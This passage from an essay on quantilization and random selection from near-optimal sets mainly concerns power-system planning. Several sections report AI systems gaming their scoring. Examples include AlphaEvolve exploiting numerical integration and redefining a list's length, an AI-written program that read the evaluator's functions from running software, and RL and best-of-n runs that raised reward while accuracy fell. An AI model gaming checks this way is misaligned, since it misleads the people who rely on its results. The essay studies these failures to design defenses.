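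The decline can also start almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to reason about legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After the full training, 141 answers on a set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against expecting one typical curve, since optimizing an imperfect score can also lead to steady improvement.

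Selection alone has a similar effect, even without training the model that writes the answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used each of three reward models to select the answers it scored highest. The standard reward model gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but a separate model standing in for human judgment rated those selections lowest. This is closest to a planner picking the cheapest design from a list, although the judge was also a model with errors.

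Heavy tails are probably not the main cause. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also suspect that the errors are not independent of true quality, although their more reassuring theorem requires independence. Longer answers and extra citations fit that suspicion, since a model can steadily increase either to raise its score, much like the omitted attribute in the first example.

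### Numerical checks and evaluation programs

A search can exploit flaws in how solutions are scored even when the problem has an exact mathematical definition. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an evaluation program scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for new versions. The system improved on the best known solutions to several problems, but it also exploited weaknesses in the evaluation, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, a computer can check that a function is positive at only a finite number of points, and the function may be negative between them.

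The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its size. Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. The evaluation program calculated the overlap by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method. The exploitation was obvious because the function got "impossibly high scores". The researchers would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, a restriction that worked well on similar problems.

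They could recognize the false scores because a theorem ruled them out. Energy planners have no theorem about the lowest possible real cost of a power system, so a false saving of 2% would look like an ordinary good result.

Checking the setup in advance helps only partly. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. An AI critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment and caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared often during the search. In one case, the system created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. The researchers relied on interviews and logs and did not count how many experiments were affected.

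According to the 2022 study of reward models, its models were unlikely to manipulate their evaluators because they were not capable enough, and its curves might not hold for models that could. Some AI-written programs now do this. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote algorithms for a cloud-computing task. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while solutions that exploited the evaluation typically scored above 0.015. One exploit searched the running software for the evaluation functions and used them to test its own candidates. Because the highest scores came from exploits, a random draw among the top scorers would also have picked one. The researchers discarded every solution that scored above 0.015, but they could do so only because they had inspected the programs and knew roughly how well a genuine one could score.

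Better evaluation programs can close such loopholes. *AgentDiscover* (2026) found and corrected weaknesses in several evaluators from earlier work, and *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, largely eliminated the exploitation by changing its metric. There is no good estimate of how common the problem is across AI research. The largest recent collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 26 firsthand accounts of AI behaviour, but its editors chose them for being surprising.

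Evolutionary searches like AlphaEvolve can also turn a rare error into a common one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with a falsely high score can dominate the choice of parents, so its flaw spreads through the population. A design that started as one in 10,000 may then have thousands of descendants with the same false discount. If they make up a tenth of the final population and have the best scores, a draw from the top 10% is certain to pick one of them. A random draw protects the planner against rare errors only if they are still rare in the set of designs it draws from.

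## Quantilized selection and what it guarantees

Jessica Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm a quantilizer can do through effects the model leaves out. If the base distribution γ describes the designs human engineers tend to propose, and the user sets γ before the search begins, this harm is at most a known multiple of the expected harm from the engineers' own designs.

### The selection rule

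To quantilize with $q$ = 20%, a planner could draw 1,000 designs from γ, compute the modelled cost of each, keep the 200 cheapest and pick one of those with equal probability. A design that engineers propose often will appear several times among the 1,000, so if it is cheap enough to be kept, it is more likely to be picked than a kept design they propose rarely.

The exact rule works with the probabilities themselves. It goes through the designs from the cheapest upwards, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches $q$, and divides each one by $q$ so that they sum to one. This is the result for four designs and $q$ = 25%:

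| Design | Modelled cost | Probability under γ | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 billion | 5% | 20% |
| B | €101 billion | 15% | 60% |
| C | €102 billion | 30% | 20% |
| D | €104 billion | 50% | 0% |

A and B use up 20 of the 25 percentage points, C gets the remaining 5, and D gets nothing. With $q$ = 100%, the planner draws from γ, which amounts to imitating the engineers. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an exact optimizer over the designs with nonzero probability under γ.

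MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough. Plain satisficing still allows exact optimization. For example, a rule that accepts any design within 5% of the lowest modelled cost lets a planner pick the cheapest design every time. Quantilization also limits how often the planner may pick each acceptable design.

### Why the hidden harm has a limit

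In the table, A and B became four times as likely as before, and no design gained more than that. In general, if $Q(x)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing design $x$,

$$Q(x) \le \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}.$$

Let $h(x)$ be the harm that the model leaves out, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(x)$ and adding up over all designs gives Taylor's bound:

$$E_Q[h] = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \gamma(x)\,h(x) = \frac{E_\gamma[h]}{q}.$$

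A draw from the best 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of a draw from γ, and a draw from the best 1% has at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is or which designs cause it.

The two errors compared in the previous section show when the bound is useful. In the first, one design in 10,000 looked cheap but really cost €30 billion more, so the average harm under γ was €3 million. The bound for a draw from the cheapest 10% is therefore €30 million, which is exactly the draw's expected harm. In the river-water error, the average harm under γ was €1.5 billion, so the bound is €15 billion. This bound is no help because even the worst design does only €3 billion of harm.

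Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a lower modelled cost. Suppose a rule gives some design $x^*$ a probability above $\gamma(x^*)/q$. If the hidden harm lies entirely in that design and has size $1/\gamma(x^*)$, the average harm under γ is 1, but the rule's expected harm is above $1/q$, which breaks the limit. A rule that respects the limit for every possible harm must therefore keep the probability of each design at or below $\gamma(x)/q$. To minimize modelled cost under that cap, a rule must give the cheapest designs their maximum probability first, which is what a quantilizer does.

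An exact optimizer puts all its probability on one design. If γ gives 10,000 designs equal probability, the optimizer's hidden harm can be 10,000 times the average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many methods that combine optimization with imitation have the same weakness. They maximize a weighted sum of the score and the similarity to human examples, so they can select a single action whose harm is arbitrarily large.

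### A guarantee on real cost

A limit on harm does not tell the planner whether the savings are worth it. For that, Taylor has a second result, about the error of the whole estimate. Let $M$ be a design's modelled cost and $R$ its real cost, and suppose that the model is wrong by at most $k$ on average over the designs in γ, counting errors in both directions as positive. The same argument, with the error in place of the harm, gives

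$$E_Q[R] \;\le\; E_Q[M] + \frac{k}{q}.$$

A smaller $q$ lowers the average modelled cost but raises the allowance for error. If the modelled costs of the designs in γ are spread evenly over a range $S$, the best fraction $q$ lies on average $qS/2$ above the cheapest. The expected real cost then exceeds the lowest modelled cost by at most

$$\frac{qS}{2} + \frac{k}{q},$$

which is smallest at $q = \sqrt{2k/S}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2kS}$. The table takes $k$ = 0.1% and gives everything as a percentage of the lowest modelled cost:

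| Fraction $q$ | Bound for $S$ = 5% | Bound for $S$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 2.6% | 25.1% |
| 20% | **1.0%** | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 6.3% | 1.7% | **3.2%** |
| 1% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| 0.01% (one design in 10,000) | 1,000% | 1,000% |

In the flatter landscape, the planner can draw from a fifth of the designs instead of a sixteenth, and its guarantee is about three times better. Weak selection adds little modelled cost there because even the designs near the bottom of the ranking have low modelled costs. The choice of $q$ also does not need to be exact. The bound has the same form as the cost of a power cable, $aA + b/A$, so doubling or halving the best $q$ raises the bound by only 25%.

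A planner can compare the guarantee with a fallback. If an existing design has a known real cost 2% above the lowest modelled cost, quantilizing is worthwhile in the flatter landscape, where the bound is 1.0%, but not in the steeper one. In Taylor's version, the fallback is to do nothing, and the agent acts only if the guarantee is better than that.

An average error of 0.1% is very optimistic for an energy model. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5% average about 4% in size. Error that all designs share does not count towards $k$, but the remaining error may still be several percent. Once $k$ is more than half of $S$, the formula gives a $q$ above 100%, and drawing from γ without selection gives the best guarantee. In the river example, $k$ is 1.5% and $S$ is 0.01%, so selecting by modelled cost can gain almost nothing and lose a lot.

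This is consistent with the earlier finding that, with independent normal errors of equal size, the cheapest design has the lowest expected real cost. The term $k/q$ covers the worst case, in which all the error is in the designs that the draw favours. A planner with good reason to think that the errors are plain noise can use that knowledge to do better. The guarantee is for planners who know roughly how large the errors are but not which designs they affect.

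### What γ has to be like

Both bounds are multiples of something measured under γ, so they are only as good as γ. If the hidden harm of the engineers' designs averages €1 billion, the harm from a draw from the best fifth could average as much as €5 billion. Choosing γ for physical designs is a separate problem. The guarantee also covers only a single draw, and a plan made up of many separate draws can do far more harm.

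Selection can also remove useful features whose benefits the model omits. Suppose the engineers' designs are identical except that half include reserve power plants, which cost €0.5 billion and prevent €2 billion in blackout damage, and the model leaves out blackouts. A draw from the cheapest half then never includes the reserve. It saves €0.25 billion on average compared with γ, but expected blackout damage rises from €1 billion to €2 billion. The harm has exactly doubled, which the bound allows, but imitating the engineers would have been better.

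The model's average accuracy under γ, which the bound requires, is much easier to check than its accuracy at the optimum. A modeller can draw some designs from γ, study them in more detail and estimate $k$. A sample of 100 will almost certainly miss a 30% error that affects one design in 10,000, but such an error adds only 0.003% to $k$, or 0.015% to the bound at $q$ = 20%. Moderately rare errors are a bigger problem. If one design in a hundred has a 30% error, that adds 0.3% to $k$, and a sample of 100 misses it more than a third of the time.

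### When imitation or optimization does better

Carey asked how the best rule depends on what the model might be leaving out. The analysis assumes only that the omitted effects, with harms and benefits added together, cost at most $k$ on average under γ. Translated into costs, the results are these:

| What the model may omit | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits up to a limit | Quantilizer |
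| Harms up to a limit, benefits of any size | Exact optimizer, or a plain draw from γ |
| Harms and benefits of any size | A plain draw from γ |

The guarantee can fail when some designs have hidden benefits, because these can cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose γ contains two equally likely designs. The cheaper one has a hidden harm of €50 billion and the other a hidden benefit of €50 billion. The omitted effects average zero, but a draw from the cheapest half always picks the harmful design. Taylor's bound on real cost avoids this cancellation by counting all errors as positive, so $k$ would be €50 billion here.

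In infrastructure planning, the hidden harm usually has a limit, which can favour the exact optimizer. If no design's hidden harm exceeds 3% of the lowest modelled cost, the optimizer's real cost is at most 3% above that lowest cost. With $k$ = 0.1%, the quantilizer's bound is 1.0% in the table's flatter landscape and 3.2% in the steeper one. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee in the flatter landscape, but the optimizer's is slightly better in the steeper one.

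### The objection from bits

Some critics see the quantilizer as a version of an old idea, an optimizer that is allowed to output only a few bits. In a fixed list of designs drawn at random from γ, about one in a hundred belongs to the best 1%, so an optimizer that can name only one of the first few hundred entries will almost certainly find one that good. Naming one entry in a hundred takes 6.6 bits. Conversely, if γ gives more probability to designs with short descriptions, a design that takes $n$ bits to describe has a base probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with a $q$ of about that size does at least as well as the best such design. AI safety researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not enough, so the critics concluded that quantilizing was not enough either.

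Defenders accept the equivalence but reply that the danger depends on γ. If γ consists of random motor commands for a humanoid robot, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, so only a minuscule $q$ will produce anything useful, and that leaves a great deal of room for optimization. If γ instead consists of people's attempts to make coffee by steering the robot with a joystick, and half of these succeed, a draw from the best quarter does better than the people do on average. This draw involves only two bits of choice, and the result is still something a person did. Defenders add that two systems with equivalent outputs can work differently inside. An optimizer with a two-bit output might still look for ways to tamper with its own hardware, while a program that only samples and sorts does not look for them.

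I think the defenders have the stronger argument for planning, where γ can consist of designs that engineers would recognise. But the objection does show how little selection is involved. A draw from the best fifth uses 2.3 bits of choice, so if good designs are extremely rare in γ, a quantilizer with a comfortable guarantee will not find them.

### Early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and sees a false reward in some of them. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can miss out on almost all the true reward if the false reward is the highest. More surprisingly, the same can happen to a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If its data can't distinguish false rewards from true ones, it chooses whichever reward looks best,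 which may be false.

Their quantilizer explores all the states, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. If a share $p$ of the states is corrupt and high rewards are common enough, its average loss per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{p})^2.$$

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues explain that randomizing helps because, in practice, the corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent prefers. Randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random.

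They also found that the planner has to randomize over outcomes rather than over ways of reaching them. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, while many others lead to the same corrupt state. Softmax, a common rule that makes better-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states ends up in the corrupt one only half the time.

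An experiment tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and the goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes the observed reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
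| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Every other tile was worth at most 0.1, so all three thresholds should select the same tiles, and an even draw among them would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three rows. The results are close to these values with two or four goal tiles, but with one they fall far below at the higher thresholds. Everitt and colleagues say only that the best threshold varied. The results also varied a lot between runs, as they must when a single draw determines whether the tile is good or worthless.

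Carey then used human demonstrations in three modified video-game and robot tasks. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, but its score rewards being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but its score rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, with $q$ between 50% and 1%.

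In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high score but did badly at what the designer wanted, and the quantilizers did better. The results against plain imitation were much weaker. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1% clearly beat imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything. One likely reason they did worse is the small amount of data. There were 380 pinball demonstrations, so the best 1% is about four games, which is too few for a neural network to learn to play well. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true only of the optimizers.

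Carey also mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017. They used it to plan with a learned model of the world, which is close to the use considered here, but did not analyze in much detail why it worked.

### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling, which returns whichever of a language model's $n$ answers a reward model scores highest, is the closest method to a quantilizer in common use. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls it almost as good as a quantilizer and simpler to build.

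Best-of-n has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because a given answer $x$ appears $n\gamma(x)$ times on average among $n$ draws, so the chance of returning it is at most $n\gamma(x)$. Its average score is slightly worse. If modelled costs are spread evenly over 5%, the best of five designs lies 0.83% above the cheapest on average, compared with 0.5% for a random draw from the best fifth. With $k$ = 0.1%, the bound on real cost is 1.3% instead of 1.0%. Drawing 100 designs and picking one of the best 20 at random lowers the bound to 1.02%, close to the quantilizer's.

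Another commenter worried that a very capable AI could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply was that the candidates come from γ, not from the AI that ranks them. This is right as long as the two are separate, but an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's does not separate them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality best-of-n loses compared with a good reference policy. Up to constant factors, and once $n$ is large enough, the loss is at most

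$$\frac{A}{n} + \rho\sqrt{n}.$$

Here $A$ is large if the language model rarely writes good answers, and $\rho$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the language model's typical answers. They also proved that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, as the second term allows, so generating more answers makes the result worse.

Their error term grows more slowly than Taylor's $k/q$, which would be $kn$ here, because a root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors. A quantilizer benefits in the same way, since its allowance becomes $\rho/\sqrt{q}$ instead of $k/q$. In the example with $S$ = 5% and $k$ = 0.1%, the best $q$ was 20% and the bound was 1.0%. If the root-mean-square error is also 0.1%, which rules out rare but enormous errors, the best $q$ falls to about 7% and the bound to 0.55%.

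### Softer selection in language models

Huang and colleagues also designed a softer rule. It can select an answer only if the answer's score is above a threshold, and the chance of selection rises in proportion to how far above the threshold the score is. A quantilizer has a similar threshold but treats everything above it equally. They proved that their rule achieves the best possible guarantee, up to constant factors, and that generating more answers does not weaken the guarantee.

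They compared the two rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 8,192 answers per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single answer from the same model:

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best-of-n | Softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
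| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the top answer was worse than not selecting at all, and the softer rule avoided this loss, but with the two strongest it did no better than picking the top answer. On two other sets of questions, the softer rule usually did as well or better, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the softer rule, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best setting, which they could find because they knew the right answers. A planner choosing a power system for 2050 doesn't know the right answer, so they couldn't find the best setting this way.

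Best-of-n can lose much more accuracy on questions unlike those the reward model handles well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) raised the number of answers to 512, using OASST as the reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues consider rules like Huang's too conservative because they guard against all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtract a penalty from the score of any answer on which that network predicts badly. This method uses no random draw. With the penalty, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the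 smallest penalty gave 80.3% and 22.1%. On the harder tasks, choosing the most typical answer therefore worked better than any use of the score. Similarly, under Taylor's formula, it is best not to select at all when the error is large compared with the differences in score.

The decline may be hard to avoid by other means. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for a broad class of selection rules that includes best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the selection strength at which to stop.

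Results for robots are more modest. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier scored 75 candidate actions, and the robot's software drew one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be drawn. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest one lost most of the gain because it used the scores too little. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of verifier error.

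## Drawing a design at random from a near-optimal set

Anyone can sample from a language model's base distribution by asking it for another answer. A power system planner has no ready-made distribution, so someone has to decide which designs γ contains and how likely each one is. Making every design in the near-optimal set equally likely is an obvious choice, but it has two problems. The meaning of "equally likely" depends on how the modeller lists the options, and in a model with many decisions, an even draw uses up almost all the slack.

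### A slack is not a quantile

A planner can limit a random draw in two easily confused ways. The slack rule allows every design whose modelled cost is within ε of the lowest. The quantile rule, which a quantilizer follows, allows the best fraction $q$ of γ, whatever those designs cost.

Designs A to D from the previous section have modelled costs of €100, €101, €102 and €104 billion and base probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. A slack of 1% accepts A and B. If the planner draws between them in proportion to γ, this matches a quantilizer with $q$ = 20%, and each design becomes five times as likely as before. A slack of 0.5% accepts only A, whose probability rises twentyfold. The slack rule therefore limits only the modelled cost, and the quantile rule limits only how much more likely a design can become.

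The difference matters most when an input error makes a design look too cheap. Suppose such an error creates a fifth design with a modelled cost of €90 billion and a base probability of 0.1%. A slack of 1% now sets the limit at €90.9 billion, which excludes the other four designs, so the planner picks the erroneous one every time, just as an exact optimizer would. A quantilizer with $q$ = 20% picks it once in 200 draws. The slack rule does worse because its limit depends on the cheapest design. With a fixed limit of €101 billion, perhaps based on a design that engineers have checked, it would also pick the erroneous design only about once in 200 draws.

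### Planners that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on planners that try to meet a target instead of maximizing a score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), he and his co-authors call the target an aspiration set, a convex region of acceptable values for one or more totals in which no point is preferred to another. Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most €1 each. For a power system, the region could combine a range of costs with a limit on water use.

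When the target limits a single total, such as cost, the method mixes two options. Suppose the expected cost must be at most €101 billion. The planner picks the first option by any rule, including a random draw, and it costs €103 billion. The planner then picks a second on the other side of the target, say at €100 billion, and gives the first the highest probability that the target allows. That probability is one third, since a third of 103 plus two thirds of 100 is 101. In a plan with several steps, the planner sets a new target after each step so that the average over all possible outcomes still meets the original one.

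The target applies only to the average. This planner has a one-in-three chance of building the design that costs €103 billion, which a slack of 1% would have excluded. For a system that people build only once, a target for the average is a weaker guarantee than a limit on every design.

Dima and colleagues first describe a quantilizer as drawing from the top percentage of a base distribution γ, and later as a satisficer that gives every option above some threshold a positive probability. The two descriptions agree only if the threshold is a quantile of γ. Their own planner needs no γ, so the limit of $1/q$ on hidden harm does not apply to it. They suggest using safety criteria to choose the free candidate. One such criterion is similarity to a default policy learned from people doing similar tasks, and this policy comes close to a γ. They advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright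 and prefer a draw that favours actions that do well on them.

They also consider plain random choice a useful precaution, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This precaution does little against common harms, such as the one in the river-water example. Dima and colleagues tested how much computation their method needs, but not whether it prevents harm.

### How dimension uses up the slack

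Suppose the cheapest design leaves out $n$ options, and each could be added at a constant extra cost per unit. Every near-optimal design spends some of the slack on each option and leaves the rest unspent. If all these designs are equally likely, drawing one is like cutting the slack at $n$ random points into $n+1$ pieces. The pieces have the same average length, so on average $1/(n+1)$ of the slack remains unspent. With a lowest cost of €100 billion, a slack of 5% and ten options, on average each option receives €0.45 billion and the drawn design costs €4.55 billion more than the cheapest one.

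The geometric version of the argument covers any corner of a linear program. Close to the corner, the designs with an excess cost of at most $t$ form a pyramid with its tip at the cheapest design. Doubling $t$ doubles the pyramid in each of its $n$ dimensions, so its volume grows as $t^n$. For a uniform draw with slack ε, this gives

$$P(\text{excess} \le t) = \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}, \qquad E[\text{excess}] = \int_0^{\varepsilon}\left(1 - \frac{t^n}{\varepsilon^n}\right)dt = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\varepsilon.$$

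Now let γ be uniform over all designs with an excess cost up to $E$. The best fraction $q$ reaches up to an excess cost of $q^{1/n}E$:

| Dimensions | Average excess, draw from γ | Highest excess in the best 1% | Average excess, draw from the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667$E$ | 0.100$E$ | 0.067$E$ |
| 10 | 0.909$E$ | 0.631$E$ | 0.574$E$ |
| 100 | 0.990$E$ | 0.955$E$ | 0.946$E$ |

In two dimensions, keeping the best 1% removes nine-tenths of the average excess cost. In 100 dimensions it removes less than 5% of it, although the planner still accepts up to a hundred times the hidden harm of γ. A quantilizer based on volume therefore barely optimizes when there are many decisions. In ten dimensions, it would need a $q$ of one in ten billion to get within $0.1E$ of the lowest cost.

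These figures are the worst case for a linear program. Shrinking the near-optimal set halfway towards the cheapest design produces only feasible designs, with at most half the slack, so at least $(1/2)^n$ of the volume lies in the cheaper half of the cost range. More generally, the cheapest fraction $t$ of the range contains at least $t^n$ of the volume. Real sets often have a larger share of their volume near the optimum than the pyramid does. Limits on land or fuel can cut off the pyramid's wide end, and a direction in which designs tie exactly does not count towards $n$. In a smooth valley, where the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, the volume grows only as $t^{n/2}$, so 100 dimensions behave like 50 in the linear case.

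The value of $n$ depends on what the planner randomizes. In *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2020) estimate that a modern energy model has about 100 dimensions for investments alone and about a million with operating decisions. An even draw over all of them would also randomize how every plant and battery runs in every hour, and would use up slack on pointless operation. Drawing a few total capacities and letting the solver optimize the rest is more sensible. With eight capacities, the average excess cost is at most eight-ninths of the slack.

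### An even draw depends on the list of options

Suppose wind and solar power cost the same and must together provide 100 gigawatts (GW). If the model has one wind region and one solar region, an even draw gives 50 GW of wind on average. If the modeller splits the wind region into ten smaller ones and changes nothing else, an even draw over the eleven capacities gives 91 GW of wind on average, because each capacity averages one eleventh of the total. The chance that solar provides more than half falls from 50% to $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The barrier method's "middle" had the same defect when one turbine appeared twice in the input file.

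Adding the ten regions back together does not remove the ambiguity. Many more combinations of regions add up to 90 GW of wind than to 10 GW, so a draw that is even over the totals is uneven over the detailed designs, and vice versa. Pedersen and colleagues call this effect multiplicity and note that working out the difference takes a great deal of computation.

Pedersen and colleagues treat a value that many designs share as robust, and more likely to be built, because planners can reach it in several ways. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that how often a value appears among the generated designs is unrelated to how likely it is in reality. The wind example supports their objection, since drawing new borders on a map made wind-heavy designs much more common. The idea of robustness still has some merit if the ten sites are real, because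 a project that loses one can use the other nine.

Drawing in two stages avoids the problem with regions. The planner first draws total wind and total solar capacity, then divides each among its regions, so wind averages 50 GW however many regions there are. But the modeller still has to choose the categories. Hajikazemi and Steinke use eight capacities, including three kinds of wind power and two of solar. Another modeller could reasonably have used one of each.

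But changing the units is harmless. Measuring solar panels in square metres instead of kilowatts multiplies every volume by the same factor, so a uniform draw stays uniform.

### Where γ could come from

Taylor's guarantee is best suited to designs proposed by engineers. These reflect knowledge missing from the model, such as which valley floods, and society already has some experience of the harm such designs do. But there are few such proposals. If 50 teams each submit one design for a national grid, the best tenth is five designs, and a badly flawed one among them has a 20% chance of being selected. The teams may also have used the same cost model to prepare their proposals, in which case γ already gives extra weight to designs that exploit the model's errors, and drawing from it at random offers little protection.

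The real costs of past projects are on record, so a planner can compare them with the modelled costs and estimate the average error $k$ that the bound on real cost requires. This works for cables, substations and single wind farms, which engineers have built many times. But nobody has built a carbon-free power system for a whole continent, so there are no past projects to compare. The record may also look too good, because it leaves out cancelled projects.

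A planner can get as many designs as they want by drawing a few total capacities evenly from the near-optimal set, and other people can reproduce the draw. However, the average harm of these designs is unknown, so a limit of five times that average is of little use. The set also depends on the model's errors. Suppose a missing cost makes designs with a certain kind of coal plant look at least 6% cheaper than any design without it. With a slack of 5%, every design in the set then includes such plants, so no method of drawing from the set can avoid them.

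The random draw protects only against errors in the quantities that it randomizes. Hajikazemi and Steinke's eight totals do not specify how much of each technology to build in each of the model's 34 regions, so an exact optimizer would set those amounts after the draw. If the wind data for one region are too high, the optimizer will place turbines there nearly every time, whatever total the planner has drawn.

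For a system without precedents, a workable compromise might be to draw one of the engineers' proposals and vary its capacities at random within the range that the proposals cover. This would yield enough designs for a quantilizer while staying close to what people would suggest. The quantilizer's guarantee would still depend on the variations being about as safe as the originals, which engineers could check on a sample.

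### Hit-and-run and other ways to sample

Hit-and-run is a method for drawing evenly from a convex region with many dimensions. The program starts at a design $x$ inside the set and picks a random direction $d$. It works out how far it can move forwards and backwards before breaking a limit, jumps to a random point on that stretch of line, and repeats. A move of length $\lambda$ respects limit $i$ as long as

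$$a_i^\top (x + \lambda d) \le b_i,$$

so each jump needs only simple arithmetic. After enough jumps, the program is equally likely to be anywhere in the set, wherever it started.

The program may need a very large number of jumps, because it is slow to leave narrow corners, where most directions hit a limit almost at once. *Overelaxed hit-and-run Monte Carlo for the uniform sampling of convex bodies* (2014) identifies this as one of the method's bottlenecks and changes the jumps so that the program leaves corners faster. The cheapest design of a linear program is at a corner, so it can be a bad place to start.

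Pedersen and colleagues instead cut the near-optimal set into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and drew from each in proportion to its volume. Within a simplex, they weighted the corners by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at random points, as the slack was cut up above. This method produces more than 100,000 designs a minute, and they drew 500,000 for a European electricity system with a slack of 10%. However, they could not compute the set's shape above ten dimensions, even with 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

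Giving the solver a random objective each time does not produce an even draw, although it looks like a simpler way to sample. As *On the computation of the cosine measure in high dimensions* (2025) notes, a linear program with a random objective necessarily returns a corner. It also returns some corners much more often than others. In a triangle with angles of 10°, 85° and 85°, a random direction leads to the sharp corner 47% of the time and to each of the others 26% of the time, although very little of the area is near the sharp corner. These extreme designs are also expensive. When Pedersen and colleagues minimized and maximized capacities one at a time, every design they found used the entire slack.

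The choice of units affects a search in random directions, though not an even draw. In a small model in *Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024), solar panels were measured in square metres and had much larger values than the other technologies. The search therefore concentrated on solar power, and rescaling the variables enlarged the region it found by 10%. Some published versions of the method use only positive coefficients, and in this model they found regions less than a tenth of the true size.

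Averaging the corners gives designs inside the set. Lau and colleagues do this in seconds or less, and let users set the weights or add new limits, for instance on gas plants. But random weights on several hundred corners nearly always give a design close to the average of them all, so this is not an even draw either. Averaging also requires a convex model, because the average of a design with one nuclear plant and a design with none has half a plant.

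### What planners can now compute

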